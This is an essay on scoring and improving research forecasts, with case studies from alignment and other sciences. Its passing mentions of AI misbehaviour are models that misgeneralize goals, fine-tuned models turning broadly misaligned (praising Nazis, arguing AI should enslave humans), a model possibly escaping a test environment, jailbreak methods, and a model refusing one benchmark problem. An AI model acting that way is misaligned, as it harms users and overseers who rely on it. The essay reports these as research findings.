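Someone who said 0.5 every time would score 0.25 on the Brier scale and 0.69 on the logarithmic one. Two of the five events happened, so the base rate was 0.4, and always saying 0.4 would score 0.24 and 0.67. The second comparison is demanding because nobody knew the base rate beforehand. The forecaster beats both, but five forecasts prove very little. If the last experiment had gone the other way, the forecaster's Brier score would have been 0.118.

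Both scores reward honesty. Suppose a researcher believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*. Her expected Brier penalty is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

She cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when she reports what she believes. Her expected logarithmic penalty is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Setting its derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives *p*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), whose only solution is again *q* = *p*.

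With some reasonable-looking scoring rules, forecasters learn to exaggerate their confidence. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believed an outcome was 60% likely would expect a penalty of 0.48 for forecasting 60% and only 0.40 for forecasting 100%.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for forecasts near certainty. A wrong forecast made with 99% confidence gets a Brier penalty of 0.98, not much more than the 0.81 for one made with 90% confidence. The logarithmic penalty doubles, from 2.3 at 90% to 4.6 at 99%, and is infinite at 100%. The Brier score suits everyday practice better, because one reckless answer cannot dominate a year of forecasts. The logarithmic score is better for questions where misplaced certainty is especially harmful, such as whether a model could escape from a test environment.

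### Calibration and telling cases apart

A Brier score reflects two skills that need different practice. Suppose half of all experiments in some area succeed, and three researchers forecast the results. Two of them can sort the experiments into two equal groups with success rates of 80% and 20%.

| Researcher | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% for everything | 0.25 |
| Second | 80% for the better group, 20% for the rest | 0.16 |
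| Third | 95% for the better group, 5% for the rest | 0.1825 |

The first researcher is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a good experiment from a bad one. The third is overconfident but would choose the same experiments as the second. Statisticians call the improvement from sorting "resolution" (0.09 for the second and third researchers) and the penalty for poor calibration "reliability" (0.0225 for the third). Each researcher's score is 0.25 minus resolution plus reliability.

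Separating calibration from resolution shows what has improved when a score gets better. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) set a rule for this before its results were known. If a new forecasting method's gain came more from calibration than from resolution, the report had to state this and could not credit the extra information given to the method. A researcher can apply the same rule to her own scores. *16 types of useful predictions* notes that almost any question can help improve general calibration, but learning to be right more often in a particular field requires questions about that field, which are hard to find.

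### Forecasting a size

Often the interesting question is how large an effect will be. The researcher can answer with an 80% interval, chosen so that she gives the result a 10% chance of falling below it and a 10% chance of falling above it. Ning and colleagues score such an interval by taking its width and, if the result falls outside, adding 10 times the distance from the result to the nearer end.

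With the multiplier of 10, an honest interval has the lowest expected penalty here too. Raising the upper end by one point always adds one point to the penalty, but removes 10 if the result lies above it. This lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of a result above the upper end is more than 10%.

Scoring a forecast as an interval can be fairer than scoring it as a yes-or-no question, as an example from *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) shows. Before running a neural network on a standard search algorithm, Mohsenvand gave an 80% chance that it would score between 70 and 80. It scored 69.29. The yes-or-no penalty is 0.64, and it would have been the same if the network had scored 20. The penalty for an 80% interval is 10 for the width plus 7.1 for the miss, or 17.1. A more cautious interval from 65 to 85 would have contained the result but received a penalty of 20.

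Forecasters tend to make their intervals too narrow. In one set of experiments by Ning and colleagues, language models' 80% intervals contained the result only about half the time. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026), an AI model forecast the scores of small networks it had built, and 9 of its 19 intervals contained the actual score. On one task, it predicted a score between 0.72 and 0.85, but the network scored 0.575. In two of its three largest misses, the model had named the right mechanism but misjudged how much it mattered. Someone who records only whether an explanation was correct would miss that kind of error.

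A researcher whose 80% intervals contain only half of her results can correct for this by making the intervals wider, about 1.9 times as wide if her errors roughly follow a bell curve.

### The maze questionnaire

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right area. When it was placed elsewhere after training, the mouse sometimes ignored it and went to the top-right corner. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system competently pursues a goal that its developers did not intend.

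In 2023 Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, studied this network with Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer. Turner favored shard theory, which holds that training gives an AI system several goals that become active in different contexts. The three made individual predictions throughout the project. They wanted to guard against hindsight bias, and to see where they could really tell what would happen and where they were surprised. Before publishing the results, Turner invited readers to do the same. The questions included these:

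- Which features of a maze will strongly affect whether the mouse goes to the cheese?
- Does the network have a single objective, several goals that depend on context, or something weirder than both?
- Is anything that steers the mouse's decisions stored in an obviously interpretable way, so that changing it changes where the mouse goes?
- In at least 75% of random mazes, can the team easily send the mouse to a range of places by editing at most 0.01% of the network's activations (the numbers it computes along the way)? What about 0.1%, 1% or 10%?

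Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) reported in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* that the mouse had several goals that depended on context. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, three distances predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese." About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of activations) tracked where the cheese was. When the team replaced the activations in these channels with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value often drew the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze.

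Three readers gave clear probabilities on both the second and third questions. Taking the team's conclusions as the answers, their Brier penalties are:

| Reader | Several goals that depend on context | Penalty | Interpretable steering | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.25 |
| B | 20% | 0.64 | 90% | 0.01 |
| C | 15% | 0.72 | 90% | 0.01 |

Reader A did best on one question and worst on the other, so two questions are too few to rank the readers. Reader C, who had been studying a network trained on a related game, gave a single objective 80% probability.

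The questions are also ambiguous enough that people could dispute the scoring. Reader B gave 70% to "something weirder," and could point out that the team found the mouse's goals richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the corner." The team's leader also had a favorite theory about the question the team was judging. On interpretable steering, a fourth reader answered 99% if the question covered early detection of the cheese, and 15% if it meant the input to the network's last layer.

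The editing question is even harder to score. One activation is 0.003% of the total, well under the smallest threshold. But *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team's first write-up, reports that steering worked reliably toward the upper right and less well elsewhere. In the comments, Turner guessed that editing about 11 activations would succeed half the time for the top left and 14% of the time for the bottom right. It is unclear whether that counts as easily reaching "a range of places", so we can't tell which readers' forecasts for the 0.01% threshold, which ran from 1% to 40%, were closer.

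Other forecasts depended on a single phrase. Reader B gave 90% to the claim that the mouse would be more likely to take cheese closer to the top-right corner in straight-line distance, and 92% to the same claim for distance in steps, both after controlling for the other distances. When Peli Grietzer reanalyzed the data, the straight-line effect held, so that forecast received a penalty of only 0.01. Closeness in steps predicted the mouse's choice when analyzed alone, but the effect changed direction once the analysis included the other distances. Read strictly, the forecast about steps failed and received a penalty of 0.85, though it would have come true without the phrase about controlling for other distances.

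The reanalysis also shows why classifying an error before learning from it is useful. The team had expected the mouse to choose the cheese more often when the decision point was near the top-right corner, an outcome to which Reader B had given only a 35% probability. The first analysis found the opposite, but Grietzer later concluded that the reversed effect was a statistical artifact, which can arise when several measurements overlap. If the team had changed its theory of the mouse immediately, it would have based the change on a mistake in the analysis.

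Making predictions did not protect the team from every bias. The three expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, so they at first dismissed mazes where the mouse did something else as exceptions. They corrected this only late in the project. Turner also did not record a prediction before testing the most striking idea, which was to steer the mouse by moving the positive values in one channel.

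Turner did record a forecast about a related technique. Subtracting the network's usual response to cheese from its activations made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese, and Turner gave a 60% chance that a similar edit could quickly change a language model's values without retraining. Turner lowered the estimate to 35% on March 4, 2023, and raised it to 65% five days later as more results came in. After this kind of editing became well known, Turner claimed credit for having given a 60% chance that it would be "a big deal" for language models. But the original forecast was only that such edits could change a model's values, and the write-up left open whether they would work well or reliably.

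### A published forecast register

Mohsenvand published a register of every forecast made for the 18 runs and follow-ups behind the paper's main results, most of them with probabilities. Of 213 forecasts, 110 came true, 75 did not, and 28 could not be scored. The 59% success rate among scored forecasts is a poor measure of skill because the register counts a forecast as a miss whenever the event did not happen, whatever its probability. For example, Mohsenvand gave a 15% chance that a network would reach 90% on a kind of logic problem, and the network scored 50%. The register counts this forecast as a miss, though its Brier penalty is only 0.02.

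One set of three training runs had six forecasts. Only the third and fourth came true:

| Probability | Did it happen? | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | no | 0.30 |
| 30% | no | 0.09 |
| 65% | yes | 0.12 |
| 60% | yes | 0.16 |
| 45% | no | 0.20 |
| 70% | no | 0.49 |

Only two of the six predictions came true, but their Brier score is 0.228, slightly better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. *Coverage, Not Credit*, in which 19 of 28 forecasts came true, likewise describes its count as "bookkeeping, not a success rate," because some of its criteria were stricter than others.

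Many forecasts in such a register also depend on the same result. In another set of runs, Mohsenvand predicted that an average score would exceed 96.87, reach at least 97.04 and reach at least 97.5. The score was 96.55, so all three predictions were wrong. Thresholds also caused a close forecast to count as a miss, because it required an improvement of 10 points and the actual improvement was 9.8.

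The unscorable forecasts mostly concern experiments that never ran. Mohsenvand had planned to run a second round of one study only if a preliminary check succeeded. The check failed, so six forecasts about that round could not be scored. It is right to leave these out. *Natural Ungrokking* has a similar rule that an unscorable prediction never counts as a success or a failure. Without such a rule, a researcher could quietly decide after the fact that an embarrassing forecast had never had a fair test.

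The register also contains a failed prediction that provided little evidence about the theory. Mohsenvand gave a 55% chance that a network would learn to tell almost perfectly whether a graph of 500 points can be colored with two colors so that no linked points match. The network scored 50%, because training had collapsed and it gave the same answer every time. Mohsenvand then lowered the learning rate and put the chance of success on the large graphs at 15%. The new network got every one right. The training settings had caused the first failure, and Mohsenvand had treated it as stronger evidence against the network than it was.

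### Predicting papers before reading their results

Published papers supply much more practice than a researcher's own experiments, because the results already exist. The researcher reads the question and methods, writes her forecasts, and then reads the results. Titles and abstracts often reveal the main finding, so a colleague or a language model can remove them first. A researcher could make ten forecasts in an hour this way.

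The main distortion is publication bias. Turner asked readers of the questionnaire not to take its existence as a sign that the experiments had worked, and promised to publish the results either way. Few papers come with such a promise. Suppose 30% of new methods in some area work, and researchers publish 90% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. Out of 100 attempts, 27 successes and 14 failures appear in print, so 66% of published methods work. Someone who trains on these papers will learn to give a new method a 66% chance of working. That forecast is well calibrated for the next published paper, but more than double the 30% rate that applies to her own next idea.

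*Research Taste Exercises* suggests watching what happens when other people try one's ideas. This exercise has the same flaw unless the researcher also hears about the attempts that produced nothing useful.

She can reduce the problem by asking questions that publication affects less. She can predict which of two variants does better, how far performance falls when the researchers remove a component, or which test the method fails, rather than whether the method beats the baseline. She should also keep separate scores for papers and for her own experiments, since the base rates differ.

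A list of questions can also reveal the findings, so Turner added some that the team could not answer. A colleague who writes questions about a paper can likewise ask about a few effects that the paper did not find.

### Choosing what to predict

Predicting obvious results is the easiest way to get a good Brier score. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability *p* has an expected penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. If a researcher predicts every week that the training error will go down, she will get an excellent score but learn nothing. A question is useful if she is unsure of the answer or disagrees with a colleague about it, and if the answer would affect what she does next.

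For the same reason, raw scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* lists one forecaster's results over several tournaments. The forecaster placed 138th out of 2,087 in one tournament with a Brier score of 0.21, but placed higher relative to the field in another, 17th out of 378, with a worse score of 0.23. To judge her forecasting, a researcher should compare her score with a base rate or with other people's forecasts on the same questions.

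The more serious danger is that she starts choosing experiments to improve her score. An experiment whose result she is 99% sure of protects her average, but will almost certainly confirm what she already believes. One with an even chance has an expected score of 0.25, which is worse, but she learns the most from it. If a lab ranked its researchers by Brier score, they would have good reason to run uninformative experiments. It is safer to choose an experiment for what it could reveal, and only then forecast the result. It also helps to keep scores out of performance reviews. Turner told readers that someone who predicts wrongly should not rank below someone who never predicted.

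## How well researchers foresee results, replications and impact

A researcher who scores her own forecasts needs a baseline, and the obvious one is the accuracy of other experienced researchers. Several teams have asked such researchers to predict which of two AI methods works better, how an experiment will turn out, or whether a published finding will replicate (show up again when somebody repeats the study with new data). Their accuracy ranges from no better than guessing to about 80%, depending on the question. Very few of these tests come from alignment research.

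### Choosing between two AI methods

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to an everyday research decision. They took pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training. They described both methods without the results and asked which had performed better on more of the paper's benchmarks. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper, because differences in setup can make comparisons across papers meaningless.

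Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing judged 45 pairs across five topics, one of them alignment, with five researchers assigned to each topic. They had written 19 papers on average, 68% had published on the topic they judged, and they spent about nine minutes on each pair. Overall, the majority vote within each topic's group was right on 48.9% of pairs.

| Who chose | Correct, out of 45 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
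|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% | 35% to 63% |
| Best expert on each topic, picked afterwards | 27 | 60.0% | 45% to 73% |
| Language model trained on past results | 29 | 64.4% | 50% to 77% |

With only 45 pairs, the intervals are very wide, so the study cannot show that the experts were just guessing. If each expert were right 55% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would be right 59% of the time, which is well inside the interval. The result is evidence against individual accuracy as high as 60%, because under the same assumption the majority would be right 68% of the time, which is outside the interval. The model's lead of seven pairs could also be chance (p ≈ 0.13, treating the two sets of answers as independent).

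The 60% for the best expert on each topic is no evidence that any of them had skill, because Wen and colleagues picked these experts by their scores on the same pairs, which produces a high number even when everyone is guessing. If five people flip coins over nine pairs, the top scorer will get 69% right on average. The real experts partly agreed with one another, which lowers this figure, but not by enough to make 60% a sign of skill.

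The experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time. That is only about six points more than the 69% expected from five people flipping coins, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority. The 75.1% figure implies that two experts picked the same method on between 55% and 63% of the pairs.

### Whether the cues can be learned

The language model GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% on the full test set of 1,585 pairs. After Wen and colleagues trained it further on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, it scored 77%. Every test pair included at least one method published after the model's original training data ended, so that data could not have contained the answers.

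Training improved predictions of which method wins, so the descriptions must contain useful cues. The evidence that researchers miss these cues only because they see too few cases is weaker than it first looks.

One problem is that a model could do well by recognizing which of two methods is the paper's own, since researchers usually publish a method because it beat its rivals. Wen and colleagues looked for such shortcuts. The model's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer method won, and it held up when they attached the names of famous labs to the losing methods. They also had a language model propose more shortcuts and tested 289. On average, the trained model was right on 81% of pairs where the shortcut pointed to the winner and 69% where it did not. The model seems to use such features without depending on them, though Wen and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out spurious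 cues.

Unpublished ideas are a better test because nobody has selected them for success. Wen and colleagues tested the model on 33 pairs, each consisting of a new idea and its baseline. Researchers had spent about 100 hours per idea finding out which was better. The model picked the better one in 21 pairs (63.6%, 95% interval 47% to 78%). This is encouraging, but the interval includes 50%, so guessing could have produced the result.

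The scoring rule also makes the gain from training hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the methods in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, so the untrained model's score of 51.9% may understate its ability. Some of the rise to 77% could have come from more consistent answers.

People could see more cases. Working through 6,000 pairs at nine minutes each would take about 900 hours, or half a year of full-time work. Many researchers read that much over a few years, but they rarely commit to a prediction before they look at the results. Wen and colleagues also gave their experts no practice. A fairer comparison would give researchers 300 pairs with the answers, which would take about 45 hours, and then test them on new pairs.

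Until somebody tries this, the most practical hint is how the untrained model used related papers. On 600 test pairs, it scored 42% without them, 39% with their abstracts, and 53% with summaries of their full text. Abstracts alone biased it toward older methods, and someone who skims abstracts before making a forecast may have the same problem.

### The emergent misalignment survey

The best-known forecasting failure in alignment concerns emergent misalignment, which Owain Evans, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered and named in 2025. They trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or arguing that AI should enslave humans.

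Before publishing, Owain Evans and his colleagues asked other researchers how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible experimental results. The list mixed the real results with plausible alternatives so that the questions did not give the answer away. In *On Emergent Misalignment*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Evans's summary that researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility toward humans. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a follow-up paper, describes this as a failure by experts in a pre-registered survey. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans more modestly called it "a little survey."

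The survey was very useful against hindsight bias. When people online called the result obvious, Evans could point out that researchers who had not seen it had thought otherwise. One commenter, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted the result and was still surprised. He had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would change others in unpredictable ways, which was correct but so vague that it would have fit many other results.

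But the survey is weak evidence of how often alignment researchers are wrong. Evans and colleagues ran it on a result that had already astonished them, and any group of forecasters would look bad if judged only on the year's strangest findings. Ratings of surprise are also harder to score than probabilities. The 2023 questionnaire about the maze-solving mouse collected probabilities, but too few readers answered to give a meaningful average. Surveying researchers about every project in a lab for a year, including the dull ones, would give a better estimate.

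The result used to score a prediction may later change. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it sensitive to superficial features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the researchers then realized that the length of the responses explained most of the effect. Anyone who had confidently predicted the quick cure would have scored well at first but badly after this correction.

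The discovery came more from tactical judgment than from foresight. Betley explained that the team had trained the insecure models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own behavior. When the researchers asked the models to rate how well they matched human values, the models gave themselves low scores. The researchers could have ignored this odd result, but they checked whether the scores were accurate.

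People can also misjudge results they helped produce. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by about 20% in early 2025. The programmers had expected the tools to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought they had saved 20%. Each programmer finished many tasks but never did the same task both with and without the tools, so experience alone could not correct the mistake. The slowdown may not apply to later tools, and METR considers its newer data on the question unreliable.

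### Experiments in other sciences

Natural scientists predict experimental results poorly on average but have a good sense of which ones they can predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, some multiple choice, some asking for a number and some asking for a written explanation. Experts got about 20% right, and AI models between 14% and 26%. These figures are not comparable with the 48.9% for AI methods, because a guess on a numerical question will almost never be right.

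The experts also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. They were usually wrong, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models were right around 20% of the time, whatever rating they gave. If 5% was the experts' lowest accuracy and 20% their average, at most a fifth of the questions can have been in the group they answered with 80% accuracy.

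The format of the questions could explain part of this pattern. Models did better on multiple-choice questions than on numerical ones, and if people did too, they may have rated the multiple-choice questions as more predictable for that reason. Still, a researcher could easily add this kind of rating to her forecasting record. Before predicting a result, she can write down whether she thinks anyone could predict it, and later check whether she was more accurate on the results she called predictable.

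Social scientists have predicted experimental results well when they had results from similar experiments. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to predict how hard online workers would try at a tedious typing task under 15 incentives, after showing them the results for three others. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts, and highly cited professors did no better than less cited ones.

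Averaging predictions works when people make different mistakes, but it can fail completely when they make the same ones. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested 15 practitioners who had at least two years' experience with A/B tests, in which a company randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a web page. They saw screenshots of both versions from 50 tests and picked the one they thought had done better. They were right 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% of the time when they were confident. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 24 of the 50 tests.

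Yet they agreed with each other. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.53. If they chose the two versions about equally often, any two of them gave the same answer roughly 77% of the time. The correlation between their answers to the same question was 0.54. A group of *n* people with correlation ρ is worth about this many independent people:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ) = 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54) ≈ 1.8

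Fifteen opinions therefore carried about as much information as two, and their shared beliefs about web design did not predict the winner.

Dooskin's company sells predictions of A/B tests, so it benefits from evidence that human experts predict them poorly. Fifty tests are also too few to rule out some skill, since the 95% interval for agreement with the true results runs from a kappa of −0.24 to 0.17, or roughly 38% to 59% correct. The practitioners saw only screenshots and had no information about the customers, which may not be enough to predict the results.

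The study's material also shows how a collection of past cases can teach the wrong lesson. It came from a consulting agency's library, in which the new version of the page won 76% of the decided tests, whereas only 10% to 20% of new versions succeed at Google and Bing. Of the 336 winners that Dooskin checked, 148 came from tests without a statistically significant result. The predictions of the AI model Dooskin evaluated matched these doubtful answers more often than the reliable ones, perhaps because the agency and the model had learned the same conventional wisdom. Researchers who practice on past projects should likewise check whether the answer key records actual results or someone's opinion of them.

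### Why replications are easier to foresee

Researchers have had more success predicting replications. In a prediction market, they trade contracts that pay out if a finding replicates, and the price is the group's estimate of the probability. Anna Dreber and colleagues ran these markets for *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015). The markets correctly predicted the outcomes of 29 of 41 psychology studies, or 71%, compared with 58% for a survey of the same people. Colin Camerer and colleagues added markets to later replication projects in economics and social science. Across four projects with 103 replications, the markets were right 73% of the time.

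More recent results are mixed. In one set of markets on 28 classic psychology experiments, traders expected 70% to replicate, but only 57% did. Prices had a correlation of 0.43 with outcomes (95% interval 0.07 to 0.69). The largest project so far, SCORE, was funded by the US defense research agency DARPA. It attempted to replicate claims from 164 papers in the social and behavioral sciences, and about half succeeded. *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026), an overview by the population research association PAA, describes experts as "reasonably accurate" at forecasting replication.

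The apparent accuracy of researchers' replication forecasts depends on how success is defined. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the SCORE paper on replication, reports success rates from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions. A forecaster who gave every study a 60% chance would be too optimistic under some of these definitions and too pessimistic under others.

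The original paper reports much of what forecasters need to predict whether a finding will replicate. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) made these predictions from the original p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect). Their forecasts had a lower average squared error than the prediction markets, even though the traders could read the whole paper.

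Vu and Faridani's method starts from the size of the estimated effect in standard errors. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an estimate of 1.96 standard errors, the threshold for significance. If the true effect were also 1.96, a second study of the same size would reach significance half the time. But many estimates that barely reach significance come from smaller effects and good luck, so the real chance is lower. Vu and Faridani estimate how common effects of each size are in a field, work out which sizes are likely given the p-value, and average the chance of a significant result over those sizes.

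In experimental economics, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has an estimated 25% chance of reaching significance again in a study of the same size. At 0.01 the chance is 40%, and it reaches 80% only when the p-value is below 0.00006. If half of a set of findings have a p-value of 0.05 and the other half 0.00006, someone who knows nothing about economics will be right about 78% of the time by predicting failure for the first half and success for the second.

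A set of published findings contains both solid results and flukes, and the p-value helps to tell them apart. Forecasters have no such number for two AI methods that nobody has run in the relevant comparison. They have to reason about how each method works, how well its inventors tuned it and how it suits the benchmarks. Pairs from the same paper are especially hard because someone already thought both methods good enough to include.

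The p-value can help an alignment researcher decide what to build on. Suppose a paper reports that a new monitor catches 6 percentage points more sabotage than the old one, with a standard error of 3 points. The estimate is 2 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.05. Even if the true improvement is 6 points, a repeat of the same size has only about a 50% chance of being statistically significant. The researcher might therefore spend a day repeating the experiment before spending three months extending it. A failed repeat would not be enough to conclude that the monitor is useless. In Vu and Faridani's economics example, a failed replication raises the probability that the true effect is close to zero only from 16% to 21%, whereas a successful one lowers it to 2%.

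### Why citations are a poor target

Influence is usually measured by citations, and how well reviewers predict them varies with the papers or proposals studied. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence followed up submissions to a large machine learning conference. Reviewers' quality scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers and a weak correlation among rejected ones. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 funded medical research proposals in the United States. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations.

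Selection may explain some of the difference. Accepted papers are similar in quality, so luck and fashion account for more of the variation in their citations. A researcher who can reliably reject a hopeless proposal may still be unable to choose between two good ones, and when deciding what to do next, she is usually choosing between ideas she already thinks are good.

Citations are an especially poor target in alignment, because they measure how much people used or discussed a piece of work rather than how much it reduced the risk from AI. A training method that makes chatbots more pleasant may get thousands of citations from people building products, while a test whose results lead a company not to release a dangerous model may get hardly any. An influential mistake also gets cited by people correcting it, while a convincing demonstration that an approach cannot work may end the research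 that would have cited it. Some important work also appears only in forum posts or inside companies.

Other researchers' opinions of a proposal are quicker to get than citations. But when Baig and colleagues collected ratings of safety proposals, the raters barely agreed with each other, which is the opposite of the problem with the A/B practitioners' answers.

### Taste measured as saved computing

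Jaffe and Sherburn's October 2026 test, *TasteVal*, scores experiment design by how much computing it saves, rather than by opinions or citations. The test has eight problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt, by a person or an AI model, gets 40 hours on one graphics processor.

If the model takes 20 hours to reach the score the expert has after the full 40, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2, meaning it has twice the expert's taste. If the model finishes behind the expert, the multiplier is the time the expert took to reach the model's final score, divided by 40 hours. If the expert took 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The overall figure is the geometric mean across problems, so multipliers of 8 and 0.5 on two problems average to 2.

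The human comparison came from 24 experts with research experience in the relevant area, with at least two on each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. Only the best attempt on each problem counted, and each problem had three experts on average, so the resulting standard is higher than a typical expert would meet and partly reflects luck.

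The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, still beat these attempts, with a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% interval, from 1.15 to 4.37, is wide because there are only eight problems and the multipliers often differ greatly between them. The model refused to work on one of the eight, but leaving that problem out for the human experts as well hardly changed the result.

How the best experts worked may be more useful than the score to someone who wants to improve. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. They also typically changed one thing at a time. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs together, so it seldom abandoned a failing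 idea partway through.

Random variation also limits how well anyone can predict results. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that even a forecaster who knew the true average for every experiment would have an error of at least 0.21, because individual runs vary by chance. Predicting "the same score as last time" gives an error of 0.61 on the same scale.

The problems in *TasteVal* are deliberately easy to score. Scoring a solution usually takes less than ten minutes, and the person or model working on it has a reliable measure of progress throughout. They don't have to choose the problem, coordinate with other people or work out what progress would mean. The strongest solutions mostly combined or adapted known techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final solutions and found no fundamentally new components. The human experts' solutions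 contained none either.

Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the problems and had two models try again, to see how much a clear score mattered. One model's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and the other's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts the models were compared with had been able to see the score. Both models usually responded by building their own tests. The weaker model mostly took its test cases from its own training data, and these often predicted the hidden score poorly.

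Alignment researchers usually have to build their own tests too. Someone studying whether a model deceives its users has to decide what counts as deception and create situations in which it might occur. If she gets this wrong, she can make quick progress on a score that has little to do with deception.

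## Many short projects with fast feedback

A researcher who makes a forecast practices one decision at a time, while in a short project she practices a series of them. She chooses a question, designs a test, interprets the result and decides whether to go on. If each project lasts days or weeks, she can repeat the series many times a year, and she loses little time to a bad choice.

### Three long projects or 24 short ones

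A 48-week working year has room for three 16-week projects or 24 two-week projects. Suppose the researcher runs two informative experiments a week either way:

| In one year | Three 16-week projects | 24 two-week projects |
|---|---|---|
| Questions chosen | 3 | 24 |
| First experiments on a new question | 3 | 24 |
| Follow-up experiments | 93 | 72 |
| Weeks spent beyond a project's second week | 42 | 0 |

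The short projects give her eight times as many chances to choose a question, narrow it to a manageable size and decide when to stop. They don't give her more practice at tactical judgment in general, because the total number of experiments is the same. Only the long projects let her practice what comes later in a project, such as pursuing an anomaly that appears in week six or deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to publish.

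After two weeks she knows only whether a question led anywhere in that time, which is a proxy for whether it deserved four months. Let *r* be the correlation between the two. By the earlier rule that *n* proxy ratings are worth *n* × *r*² finished projects, she learns more about choosing long projects from 24 short ones than from three long ones only if 24 × *r*² is greater than 3, which requires *r* to be above about 0.35. Nobody seems to have measured *r* in alignment research. It is probably high for a new way of prompting a monitor and low for a theory that takes months to work out.

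### Learning the fast skills first

Nanda's 2025 guide for new interpretability researchers sorts research skills by how soon a beginner gets feedback on them:

| Feedback takes | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to change direction; spotting a bad idea without trying it |
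| Months | Coming up with good ideas |

Choosing the next experiment is in the third row even though many experiments finish within a day, probably because it takes longer to see whether a different experiment would have been more informative.

Nanda advises people to learn the skills in this order and to "cheat" on the slowest one by taking an idea from a mentor or extending a published paper. He recommends that beginners spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. One project he suggests is to take published classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect whether a statement is true, rebuild them on a newer model, and look for cases where they fail. Because the question and method are already chosen, the beginner can concentrate on the fast skills.

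The next stage is sprints of one or two weeks, each followed by an hour or two of review. By default, the researcher moves on after each sprint unless the project is going very well, so a project becomes long only if she decides several times to continue it. In a 48-week year, she could run eight two-week sprints and give the two best projects another 16 weeks each. She would choose eight questions and, for two of them, also learn whether a promising start led to a good result.

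Nanda also sets time limits within projects. For the early throwaway projects, Nanda suggests trying another approach after two hours without learning anything, and picking another problem after two or three dead ends. Later, the limits are five hours before trying a new approach and two days before considering a new direction. Nanda also warns against switching so often that one never learns how to get unstuck.

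This program leaves taste until last. In *My Research Process*, Nanda writes that the intuitive part of taste develops slowly through repeated exposure and feedback, so a month of mini-projects can only begin to train it. But waiting until one's taste is good enough before starting a project may be worse. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah warns against trying to find the perfect problem before doing any hands-on work. Olah suggests doing a short project or helping with someone else's to become familiar with an area without a long commitment.

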